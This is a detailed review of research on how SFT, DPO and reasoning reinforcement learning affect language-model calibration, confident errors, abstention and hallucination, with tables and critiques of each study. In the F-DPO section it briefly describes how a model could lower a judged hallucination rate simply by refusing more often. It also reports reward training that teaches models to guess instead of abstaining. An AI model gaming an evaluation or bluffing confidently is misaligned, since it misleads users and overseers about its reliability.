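OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that post-training made it less so. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites that report as evidence that instruction tuning and human feedback harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

Newer measurements on open models mostly support this view. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six post-trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with their pretrained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by about 5 points on average, but it also raised calibration error in all six models, from an average of 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase remained when the researchers left out the chat formatting,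 so the training itself was the main cause. The post-trained models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the measure of confidence.

Post-training includes SFT as well as preference training, so this comparison doesn't show which stage made the model's confidence less warranted. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked Tülu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, through the stages, using the copies its developers released after each one. The researchers asked each copy 22,267 short factual questions and counted the answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

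| After | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

Confident errors became more than 13 times as common, while confident correct answers became nearly four times as common. A well-calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of its confident answers. The pretrained model met that standard, but calibration worsened with each later training stage. SFT worsened it about as much as DPO did, so preference losses are at most part of the cause.

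The paper's tables contain unexplained inconsistencies. One gives 38 confident errors for the pretrained Llama model and another gives 63, and the tables also differ on whether instruction tuning raised or lowered accuracy. The main claim, that post-training increases confident errors 10- to 35-fold, is therefore uncertain, though all the tables show more confident errors in the fully trained models than in the pretrained ones.

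Confident errors are also harder to catch. When the researchers sampled new answers, 68% of the confident errors were repeated. Agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in pretrained models (an AUROC of 0.78) but hardly at all in post-trained ones (0.51). Asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times showed that it was guessing, but repeating the question would miss most confident errors.

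### Evidence that calibration can improve

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for Qwen3. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, post-trained models were better calibrated than pretrained ones and better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

Differences in method may explain the conflict. Tao and colleagues let each model reason briefly and measured its confidence in the answer it gave. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues allowed no reasoning and measured confidence in all four options. Tao and colleagues' method also requires a model to follow detailed formatting instructions, which is difficult for a pretrained model, so it may favour post-trained ones.

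Calibration error can also fall because a model gets more answers right, even if it is no better at judging which ones are right. If a model always states 95% confidence, its calibration error is 0.40 when it is right 55% of the time and 0.21 when it is right 74% of the time. Leng and colleagues' results fit this pattern. After preference training with PPO, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 55% to 74%, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. The model's calibration error fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons, even though the researchers found that preference-trained models state high confidence more often.

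In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared the objectives more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with each of three methods and averaged the results over seven tasks.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

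DPO lowered the calibration error, but the model's confidence became slightly less useful for spotting mistakes (on GSM8K, the AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.63). SFT did much better on both measures, partly because the data included questions about whether an answer was correct, so the likelihood loss trained the model's confidence directly.

The GSM8K result is weak evidence against DPO in general. The rejected responses in the preference pairs were empty strings, so the model learned to prefer a solution over no solution rather than a correct solution over an incorrect one. Qwen3-4B had also already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures the effect of adding DPO to a model whose post-training was complete.

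### A loss with no stopping point

Huang, Li and colleagues trace overconfidence partly to the shape of the DPO loss. Let $m$ be the gap that DPO trains, the log of the preferred response's probability ratio minus the log of the rejected one's. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and its slope is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m),$$

which is negative for every finite $m$. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, even if the model has no knowledge that would justify preferring one response.

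This argument assumes that each pair has a single label. If the data contained the same pair in both orders, with 80% of raters choosing one response, the loss would be lowest at $\beta m=\ln 4$, or about 1.4. Most datasets record only one choice per pair, so this is usually reasonable. But the gap can also widen because the rejected response becomes less probable, which is one reason some researchers add a likelihood term. The slope alone therefore doesn't prove that a model becomes certain of the preferred response.

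To test the idea, the researchers trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes through the data. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. They then repeated the training, limiting how far the model could lower its loss by widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers. The limit was stricter where the original model was less sure. After eight passes, the model made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than without the limit, and accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

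After a single pass, however, the limit removed only 2% of the confident errors. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth even without the limit. The unbounded loss is therefore a risk in long training runs, but it probably explains little of the overconfidence seen after short runs.

### Training on solutions or on verdicts

In January 2026, Nikazad and Ramanujan reported an experiment on how well a model recognises its own mistakes after DPO. They sampled solutions from Llama 3.1 8B to 2,000 GSM8K problems. They then trained two versions of the model, one on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and the other on pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts (PASS or FAIL). They trained each version for one pass, about 119 steps, and tested it by having it solve a problem and then give a verdict on its own answer.

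| | No added DPO | DPO on solutions | DPO on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Own errors flagged | 67.8% (40 of 59) | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 46.3% (19 of 41) |
| Correct answers wrongly rejected | 13.4% (39 of 291) | 10.2% (31 of 303) | 4.3% (9 of 209) |

The paper gives only percentages, so the counts here are calculated from its sample sizes of 350 problems for the first two models and 250 for the third. The main finding, that DPO made the model miss more of its own errors, is based on 59, 47 and 41 wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in the share of errors caught runs from about 4 to 42 percentage points for the model trained on solutions, and from about 2 to 41 for the one trained on verdicts. A drop is likely in both cases, but its size is very uncertain. The 3.5-point gain in accuracy comes from 12 extra correct answers and could be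 due to chance. The fall in wrongly rejected answers after training on verdicts is probably too large to be due to chance.

A simple explanation for why the model missed more errors after training on correct verdicts is that it gave fewer FAIL verdicts of any kind. It failed 23% of its answers before DPO, 15% after training on solutions and 11% after training on verdicts. A model that gives fewer FAIL verdicts will also reject fewer correct answers.

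In signal detection theory, $d'$ measures the ability to tell two things apart, separately from any general tendency to say yes or no. It is about 1.6 both for the original model and after training on verdicts, but about 1.1 after training on solutions. Training on verdicts may have made the model more lenient without making it a worse judge, while training on solutions may have weakened its judgement, but the samples are too small to be sure. The leniency could have come from the training pairs, since PASS was usually the preferred verdict if most of the proposed answers in them were correct.

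The practical effect is easier to see if a FAIL verdict counts as an abstention:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added DPO | 72% | 5.4% | 23% |
| DPO on solutions | 78% | 7.4% | 15% |
| DPO on verdicts | 80% | 8.8% | 11% |

Both DPO models would give users more right answers and more wrong ones than the original model. With an error penalty of 1, both score higher than the original, but with any penalty above about 2.9, the original scores best. Whether the added confidence is unwarranted depends partly on how harmful errors are.

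Nikazad and Ramanujan don't report a run that mixed the two kinds of pair. Such a run might have kept the accuracy gain and improved the verdicts, or it might have made the model miss even more errors. They also didn't train a model on the correct solutions with the likelihood loss alone, so it is unclear whether the preference loss caused the drop or whether any further training on maths solutions would have done the same. The errors are mistakes in arithmetic reasoning, so the result may not carry over to invented facts.

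### Pairs that reward the truth

If preference training adds confidence because raters reward it, then training on pairs in which the truthful response is preferred should reduce hallucination. Chaduvula and colleagues tested this with factuality-aware DPO (F-DPO), a modified version of DPO that labels each response as factual or hallucinated.

F-DPO's first change is to swap the two responses in a pair when the preferred one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. In the Australia example, Canberra becomes the preferred answer whichever answer the rater chose.

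The second change is a margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{F\text{-}DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\bigr)\right].$$

$\Delta h$ is 1 if the preferred response is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated. If both have the same label, it is 0 and the loss is ordinary DPO. The main experiments use $\lambda=100$, so when $\Delta h$ is 1, the gap $m$ has to become very wide before the loss levels off. With $\beta=0.1$, for example, when $m$ reaches 50, updates are below 1% of their maximum size under ordinary DPO but still at 99% under F-DPO.

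The training data came from a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the responses, and a language model wrote additional false ones by inserting errors into correct answers. The final set had 45,000 pairs, 20,000 of which paired a factual response with a hallucinated one. The table shows the share of responses to held-out prompts that counted as hallucinated. All the starting models were instruction-tuned.

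| Model | Starting model | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models, which supports the view that preference training can do harm. F-DPO produced less hallucination than ordinary DPO in all seven, and less than the starting model in all but Gemma-2-2B. All the rates are multiples of 0.002, which suggests a test of 500 prompts. If so, F-DPO reduced Gemma-2-9B's hallucinations by two responses compared with its starting model.

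The margin reduced the rate more than swapping did in most of the models for which the researchers tested them separately. In Qwen3-8B, swapping alone reduced the rate from 0.302 to 0.280, the margin alone reduced it to 0.150, and both together reduced it to 0.084. The formula suggests that the margin works without swapping because it nearly removes mislabelled pairs from training. For a pair in the wrong order, $\Delta h$ is −1, which adds 100 to the gap and makes the update almost zero.

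F-DPO widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses much more than ordinary DPO does, whereas Huang, Li and colleagues want to limit it. Both methods had good results, so a wide gap may be harmful mainly when the preferred response isn't the more truthful one. But the F-DPO study didn't measure the models' confidence, and they could have become more confident in their remaining errors.

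GPT-4o-mini, which had labelled the training pairs, also scored each response from 0 to 10 for factuality. It had no reference answer, and a response scoring below 5 counted as a hallucination. F-DPO may therefore have trained the other models to give answers that GPT-4o-mini rates as factual, even when they are false. GPT-4o-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of responses. That is reassuring for ordinary questions, but the scores are probably less reliable for obscure facts, such as when a little-known botanist died.

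The test had no separate category for abstentions. The judge was instructed to look for false claims, and "I don't know" contains none, so that answer could receive a high score. In one published example, a response that declined to explain how to bypass encryption scored 9. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by refusing more often. On the held-out prompts, helpfulness scores rose for all seven models, which makes widespread refusal unlikely, although GPT-4o-mini also gave those scores.

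On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, which needs no judge, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 47.2% with ordinary DPO and rose to 58.5% with F-DPO. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, GPT-4o-mini again judged the responses. Compared with the starting models, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in six of the seven models, and F-DPO lowered it in four. Qwen3-8B's rate, only 1.7% before training, rose to 3.0% with F-DPO. On general requests, F-DPO therefore mostly avoided ordinary DPO's harm, but it didn't achieve the large reductions it had on prompts like those in its training data.

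## Whether training for reasoning increases hallucination

Reasoning RL rewards a model when its final answer is verified as correct, and developers use it mainly on mathematics and code. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether it also makes models hallucinate more on factual questions. Two studies from that year both compared DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning-trained counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. One found that R1 was less truthful, and the other found that it was more accurate.

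### Studies that found an increase

Li and Ng compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. Two of the six, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were distilled models, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning generated by R1. Li and Ng tested the models on TruthfulQA, a Chinese test called HalluQA that they scored in a similar way, and part of HaluEval, in which a model picks the correct one of two answers to a question.

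The reasoning models did much worse on all three tests. The table gives the share of truthful or correct responses for three of the pairs. Li and Ng also tested both models in the last row, though they aren't one of the six pairs.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → distilled Qwen 7B | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |
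| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → distilled Llama 8B | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 62.6% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 56.0% |

Some of the HaluEval scores are too low to measure truthfulness alone. Random guessing would score 50%, but the distilled Qwen model scored 11.6%. If its readable answers were no better than guesses, about 77% of its responses must have been unreadable. The prompt required a particular answer format, so many of the failures were probably formatting errors. The ordinary Qwen and Llama models also scored below 50%, so the problem wasn't confined to reasoning models.

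The last row goes against the general claim. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, by 3 to 8 points.

Li and Ng's manual check of 200 R1 errors is also one-sided. It covered only questions that V3 got right, so it can show how reasoning goes wrong but not how often it corrects a mistake. Most of the errors came from faulty reasoning steps. In the next largest group, the reasoning was sound but the final answer was wrong. In some other cases, R1 found what it needed but kept going and ended up with a wrong answer.

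The claim got more publicity when OpenAI (2025) published the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which included results on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. The older reasoning model o1 got 47% right, with a hallucination rate of 16%. The figures were 59% and 33% for o3, and 36% and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more false ones.

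The figures fit that explanation. OpenAI doesn't state whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of those the model attempted. On either reading, o3 attempted about 30 more questions in every hundred than o1, getting 12 more right and between 17 and 20 more wrong. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost more than about 0.7, o1 would score higher. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 got 49% right with a hallucination rate of 51%, and o1 got 47% right with a rate of 44%.

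However, o1 was also trained with reasoning RL, so this comparison is between two reasoning models rather than between models with and without that training. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

### The argument from right-or-wrong rewards

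Li and Ng also offer a theoretical explanation, based on the right-or-wrong reward. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering correctly, and let $v$ be the change to its parameters that would make the correct answer more probable. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update after each sampled answer is $v$ if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong. The average update is therefore $pv$, and Theorem 4.1 gives its variance as

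$$p(1-p)\,\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

Li and Ng describe this variance as extremely high when $p$ is small. In absolute terms it is low. With $v$ held fixed, the variance is $0.0099\,\lVert v\rVert^2$ at a success rate of 1% and $0.25\,\lVert v\rVert^2$ at 50%, which is about 25 times as much. The variance is large only relative to the mean. The standard deviation divided by the size of the average update is

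$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

which is about 10 at a success rate of 1% and exactly 1 at 50%. At 1%, the model would need to average 99 samples to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. Li and Ng sampled eight outputs per question in their own training runs. With eight outputs and a 1% success rate, 92% of the groups would contain no right answer and so teach the model nothing.

This explains why training on hard questions is slow and erratic, but it doesn't explain why the model would become less truthful. The average update still makes the correct answer more probable, and the noise doesn't favour false answers over true ones or over abstentions. (Theorem 4.2 adds that the model has to keep its answers varied to find the rewarded ones, which exposes it to more wrong ones.)

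Theorem 4.3 concerns a model that is certain of a wrong answer. Suppose a model always replies that the obscure botanist died in 1912. It never samples the right year, so every sample earns 0, every update is zero, and the model doesn't change. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum, but their proof shows that it is a minimum, because the reward can't go any lower and giving the right year any probability would raise it.

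A model that always answered "I don't know" would be stuck in the same way, because abstentions also earn 0. The theorem therefore gives a good reason why reinforcement learning may fail to remove an error the model already makes, but it doesn't show that the training creates new errors.

A simpler argument, which relies on neither theorem, is that a right-or-wrong reward always favours guessing over abstaining, so training should make models abstain less often. An experiment has tested this prediction directly.

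### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured how often four small models declined to answer unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning. They trained the models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but all the problems were answerable, so that reply never received any reward.

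Refusals became rarer in all four models on all three tests. On a set of mathematics problems that people had made unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Most refusal rates after training were close to zero. Song and colleagues call this drop in refusals the hallucination tax. They tested the same models before and after training, so differences between model families can't explain the result, whereas they could explain the differences within Li and Ng's pairs.

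They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which the only rewarded response was "I don't know". A language model made these by, for example, deleting a necessary number from an ordinary problem. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show how large the effect was:

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable mathematics, refused | 8% | 85% |
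| Unanswerable factual questions, refused | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), right | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics), right | 72% | 72% |

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed when the share was 10% but refused about 90% of the time when it was 30%. Higher shares also reduced accuracy more. At 50%, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on the answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

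Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, and that this ability carried over from mathematics to facts. The mathematics results support this: the models refused most of the unanswerable problems and still solved most of the ordinary ones they could solve before. For facts, Song and colleagues tested only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on that test, so the 99% score may partly reflect indiscriminate refusal.

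The study gives strong evidence that a right-or-wrong reward discourages abstention, and that the choice of training problems can reverse this effect. It does not establish whether a model trained this way makes more mistakes on answerable questions. OpenAI's later reasoning model GPT-5-mini abstained on more than half of the questions in SimpleQA, so reasoning training doesn't have to produce a model that always guesses.

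### The view that the training pipeline decides

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, argue that the effect depends on which training stages a model goes through. They sorted twelve reasoning models into three groups: those trained with SFT on long reasoning and then reinforcement learning, those trained with only reinforcement learning starting from a pretrained model, and those trained with only distillation.

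Yao and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary counterpart on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of trivia questions. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from their results.

| Reasoning training | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | 4 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| RL only | 3 | −2.1 | −18.5 |
| Distillation only | 5 | −2.6 | −4.0 |

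All four models trained with both stages improved on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for V3. MiMo-7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, had the largest loss, falling from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Among the distilled models, Llama 8B fell from 63.2% to 47.2% on TriviaQA, but two others gained slightly.

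These comparisons use finished models, so data, rewards and training length vary along with the stages, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The baselines also differ between the groups. In three of the four pairs with both stages, the baseline was already a chat model. In the other two groups, Yao and colleagues compared the reasoning models with what they list as base models, which are pretrained but have no further training. If ordinary chat training lowers factual accuracy, the models with both stages had an easier baseline to beat.

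For one of the four gains, Yao and colleagues compared the same Qwen3-32B weights in two modes, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning before answering raised the model's TriviaQA score from 61.1% to 65.1%. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training, because the model had that training in both modes.

### Loops, mismatches and uncertainty

Yao and colleagues attribute the losses to two behaviours. In "flaw repetition", a model repeats the same faulty reasoning in slightly different words, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. For example, when asked to recall a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone repeated one invented quotation endlessly and never gave an answer. In a "think-answer mismatch", the final answer contradicts the reasoning. One distilled model concluded in its reasoning that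 Freddie Keppard founded the Red Hot Peppers, which matched the reference answer, but then gave Fred Hager as its final answer.

Another language model checked wrong answers from one model of each type for these behaviours. For DeepMath-Zero, which had reinforcement learning only, it found repetition in 14.7% of the wrong answers on TriviaQA and mismatches in 4.3%. The figures were 5.8% and 1.0% for a model with both stages, and 17.9% and 1.7% for the distilled model.

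The two behaviours are more common where accuracy fell, but they can't account for the whole loss. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of TriviaQA questions wrong, and on about 12 of every 100 questions its wrong answer showed one of the behaviours. Even if it would have got all 12 right without the behaviours, 8 points of its 20-point drop in accuracy would remain unexplained.

An endless loop is also an unusual kind of hallucination, because it gives the user no false answer to believe. Accuracy scores count a loop, an abstention and an invented fact as the same failure. MiMo-7B's 30-point drop could therefore come largely from unfinished answers, which a developer would fix differently from a tendency to invent facts.

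Yao and colleagues also measured calibration by asking each model each question ten times and taking the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer as its confidence. In the one pair they tested with both stages, calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.146 to 0.120. It rose by 0.042 in a model trained with reinforcement learning only, and by 0.015 and 0.073 in two distilled models. These results agree with the accuracy results, but they come from only four pairs.

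Finally, Yao and colleagues tested whether the models still had information about their own uncertainty that didn't show in their answers. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity at the end of a question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The probe's reported accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero and from 63.2% to 47.2% for the distilled Llama 8B. They conclude that training destroyed some of the information.

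The probe results can't support that conclusion. Nine of the ten figures are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies elsewhere in the paper. MiMo-7B answers 15.5% of questions correctly, and its probe is also listed at 15.5%, but a probe that always predicted that the model would be wrong would have scored about 84.5%. Either the table repeats the accuracy figures by mistake or the probes predicted success on every question. Either way, the figures add no information about uncertainty to the accuracy results.

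### Why the order of the stages might matter

None of the twelve models went through reinforcement learning before SFT, so the study compares models by which stages they had and provides little evidence about the order of those stages. There are still some reasons to expect that doing SFT first would help.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can give reinforcement learning a better starting point. A model that has already learned to reason in an orderly way, stop and state its conclusion is less likely to loop or contradict itself. Hu and colleagues also review evidence that SFT harms performance on tasks unlike its training data, and that later reinforcement learning partly repairs the damage unless the model overfitted badly during SFT. This could explain why distilled models lose accuracy while models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning don't. However, most of the evidence reviewed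 comes from reasoning tasks, not factual recall.

The starting model also affects how quickly reinforcement learning teaches abstention. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the two instruction-tuned models often learned to refuse unanswerable problems within about 50 training steps, while the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B needed 100 to 150. Reinforcement learning can only reward refusals that the model produces, and instruction-tuned models may produce them more readily at the start.

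Larger changes to a model's parameters don't seem to cause the losses. Yao and colleagues found that the average parameter had changed almost 300 times as much in a 32-billion-parameter GLM model trained with both stages as in DeepMath-Zero. Yet the GLM model became slightly more accurate, while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA.

Models trained with both stages can still make confident errors. In the study by Huang, Li and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B had already been through SFT and DPO, and the final stage of reinforcement learning led to more confident errors as well as more confident correct answers.

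### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies disappears when similarly trained models are compared. Four of Li and Ng's six pairs involve distilled models, and Yao and colleagues also found that distilled models lost accuracy on average. The results differ only for models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1 is the only such model in both studies.

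*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists both studies as consistently finding more hallucination in reasoning models, although Yao and colleagues reported gains for all four models with both stages. Hu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Yao study, more accurately describe the effect of the complete pipeline as debated.

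The two results for DeepSeek-R1 could both be correct, because the tests measure different things. Yao and colleagues reported accuracy, which gives no credit for abstaining. Neither study gives abstention rates for V3 and R1, so the rates in this example are hypothetical. If V3 abstained on 20% of SimpleQA questions and R1 on 5%, the accuracies Yao and colleagues measured would imply that wrong answers rose from about 56% to 67% of all questions, even though R1 got more questions right. OpenAI did see both right and wrong answers rise when it compared o3 with o1.

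TruthfulQA, by contrast, credits abstentions, so a model that abstains less can lose points even if its knowledge is unchanged. Its questions also concern common misconceptions rather than obscure facts like those in SimpleQA.

Neither difference explains R1's fall from 70.6% to 51.8% on HaluEval. In that test, a model chooses between two answers, so it doesn't have to recall the answer unaided and can't abstain. R1 may have reasoned its way from correct choices to wrong ones, or its answers may not have followed the required format. Li and Ng also sampled from every model at a temperature of 1, while Yao and colleagues used 0.6 for both DeepSeek models. A higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random. This could do more harm to R1 because it writes much longer responses, and one bad token early on can lead to errors in the rest.

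Tests of long answers provide some support for Li and Ng. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) cite research in which DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B hallucinated more than selected ordinary models. They warn that the models' answers also differed in detail, and more detailed answers contain more claims that could be false.

### Learning from one's own false statements

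A controlled experiment from November 2026 found that reinforcement learning can teach a model false facts while making its final answers more accurate. Suppose a model is asked when a botanist died, and it reasons that the botanist studied in Leipzig, taught in Vienna and died in 1874. If only the year is correct, rewarding the final answer makes the whole response more probable, including the false claims about Leipzig and Vienna.

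Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested this on six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families. They trained the models with GRPO on 3,609 questions from TriviaQA, and separately on the same number of questions about articles and short books. They took responses with a correct final answer and had GPT-4.1-mini find a false statement in the reasoning. They turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question with three other plausible options, and checked how often the model picked its own false statement at different points in training.

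For a false statement $h$ that the model made at step $s$, their memorisation score is

$$m(h)=\frac{1}{T-s}\sum_{j=s+1}^{T}a(M_j,h)\;-\;a(M_s,h),$$

where $T$ is the last step, $M_j$ is the model at step $j$, and $a$ is 1 if the model picks the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average recall after the model was rewarded, minus the recall just before. In practice, Atmakuru and Goyal estimated it from eight saved copies of each model.

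Recall of the rewarded false statements rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. Recall of the control statements, which were false statements the models made about questions left out of training, rose by only 0.17 points. The gap appeared in every model on both sets of questions. The probability of generating the rewarded statements also rose sharply after the update, so the effect isn't limited to multiple-choice tests.

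Reasoning models often propose something, reject it and try again, which is useful in mathematics. But the models memorised false statements that they later retracted about as strongly as those they did not retract, with a difference of at most 0.18 points in any model. This fits the GRPO formula, which gives every token in a response the same advantage.

Memorisation was strongest for the hardest questions, which GRPO's advantages may also explain. A correct output gets an advantage of about 2.65 if it is the only correct one in a group of eight, but only about 0.38 if seven are correct. A false statement in the only correct output is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly. A penalty for drifting from the original model reduced memorisation by only about half a point, though its weight was small (0.001).

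The models also abstained less often. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the options with "none of the above", making that the correct choice, the models picked it 7.23 points less often after being rewarded for the false statement. Atmakuru and Goyal found no consistent change for the control statements.

This may explain why accuracy tests can miss the harm. Over two passes through the training questions, the models' performance on separate test questions improved by an average of 3.22% for TriviaQA and 8.93% for the articles and books.

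The experiment has some weaknesses. A model that picks a false statement from four options wouldn't necessarily generate it when answering a user. GPT-4.1-mini labelled which statements were false, and it flagged a false fact in between 27% and 55% of the reasoning sentences, which is high enough to suggest that it may have been too strict. The control statements came from questions the models hadn't been trained on, so part of the gap may come from exposure to the topic during training rather than from the reward. Comparing false statements from rewarded responses with false statements from penalised ones would separate the two effects.

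Still, this is the best evidence so far that reasoning RL can add false beliefs to a model, as well as making it more likely to guess. The evidence applies to training that rewards final answers to factual questions. Mathematical reasoning contains few claims about the world, so training on mathematics alone would give a model less opportunity to memorise false ones.

### Thinking longer with the same model

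The effects of training a model to reason are easy to confuse with the effects of reasoning when it answers, because reasoning models usually involve both. A developer can separate them by turning off or limiting reasoning in a trained model. In recent models, this changes how often they hallucinate surprisingly little.

*HalluWorld* (2026) is a benchmark that checks models' statements against a fully specified artificial world. On its grid-based version, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8% of the time both with reasoning disabled and with reasoning set to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated 7.2% of the time without reasoning and 8.1% with maximum reasoning.

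Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate changed more on questions about cause and effect than it did on average, rising from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at the maximum reasoning setting, while GPT-5.5's stayed at about 25%. On questions about what the model could perceive, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 2.8% to 1.0% at the high setting but rose back to 2.5% at the maximum.

These results are evidence against the idea that longer reasoning by itself increases hallucination. They can't show whether training for reasoning increases it, because GPT-5.5 had the same training at every setting. The artificial world also supplies the facts, so the test doesn't measure what happens when a model is asked for a date it saw once or never in training.

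The evidence on recall is mixed but leans towards a small benefit from reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 4 more of every 100 TriviaQA questions. Yu and colleagues cite another study in which extra computation improved recall within a single model, although responses containing a wrong fact were less accurate. They also report that a larger reasoning budget can change how willing a model is to answer. More reasoning may therefore turn some abstentions into correct answers and others into errors.

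### An experiment that could settle the question

Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a study in which a single change, with everything else matched, meaningfully improved reasoning and made the model less factually reliable. They found none, even after they relaxed the statistical requirements. They point out that this leaves the supposed trade-off between reasoning and factual reliability unproven but doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless.

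Their review covered work available by the end of August 2026, so it came before the memorisation study. That study has the controls that earlier comparisons lacked, but it trained models on factual questions and didn't test whether their reasoning improved.

To test the effect of rewards, Yu and colleagues propose randomly assigning copies of one model to different rewards, keeping the data, training budget and tests the same, and repeating each run several times. Researchers could also test the effect of the training pipeline by training some copies of one pretrained model with SFT only, some with reinforcement learning only, and some with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Half of the copies trained with reinforcement learning would get a right-or-wrong reward, and the other half would also lose points for errors.

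Each copy would then answer the same factual questions, some answerable and some not. The researchers would need to count right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and unfinished responses separately, because the existing studies disagree largely over how to treat abstentions and unfinished responses. They would also need to test the copies on mathematics to confirm that the training had improved reasoning.

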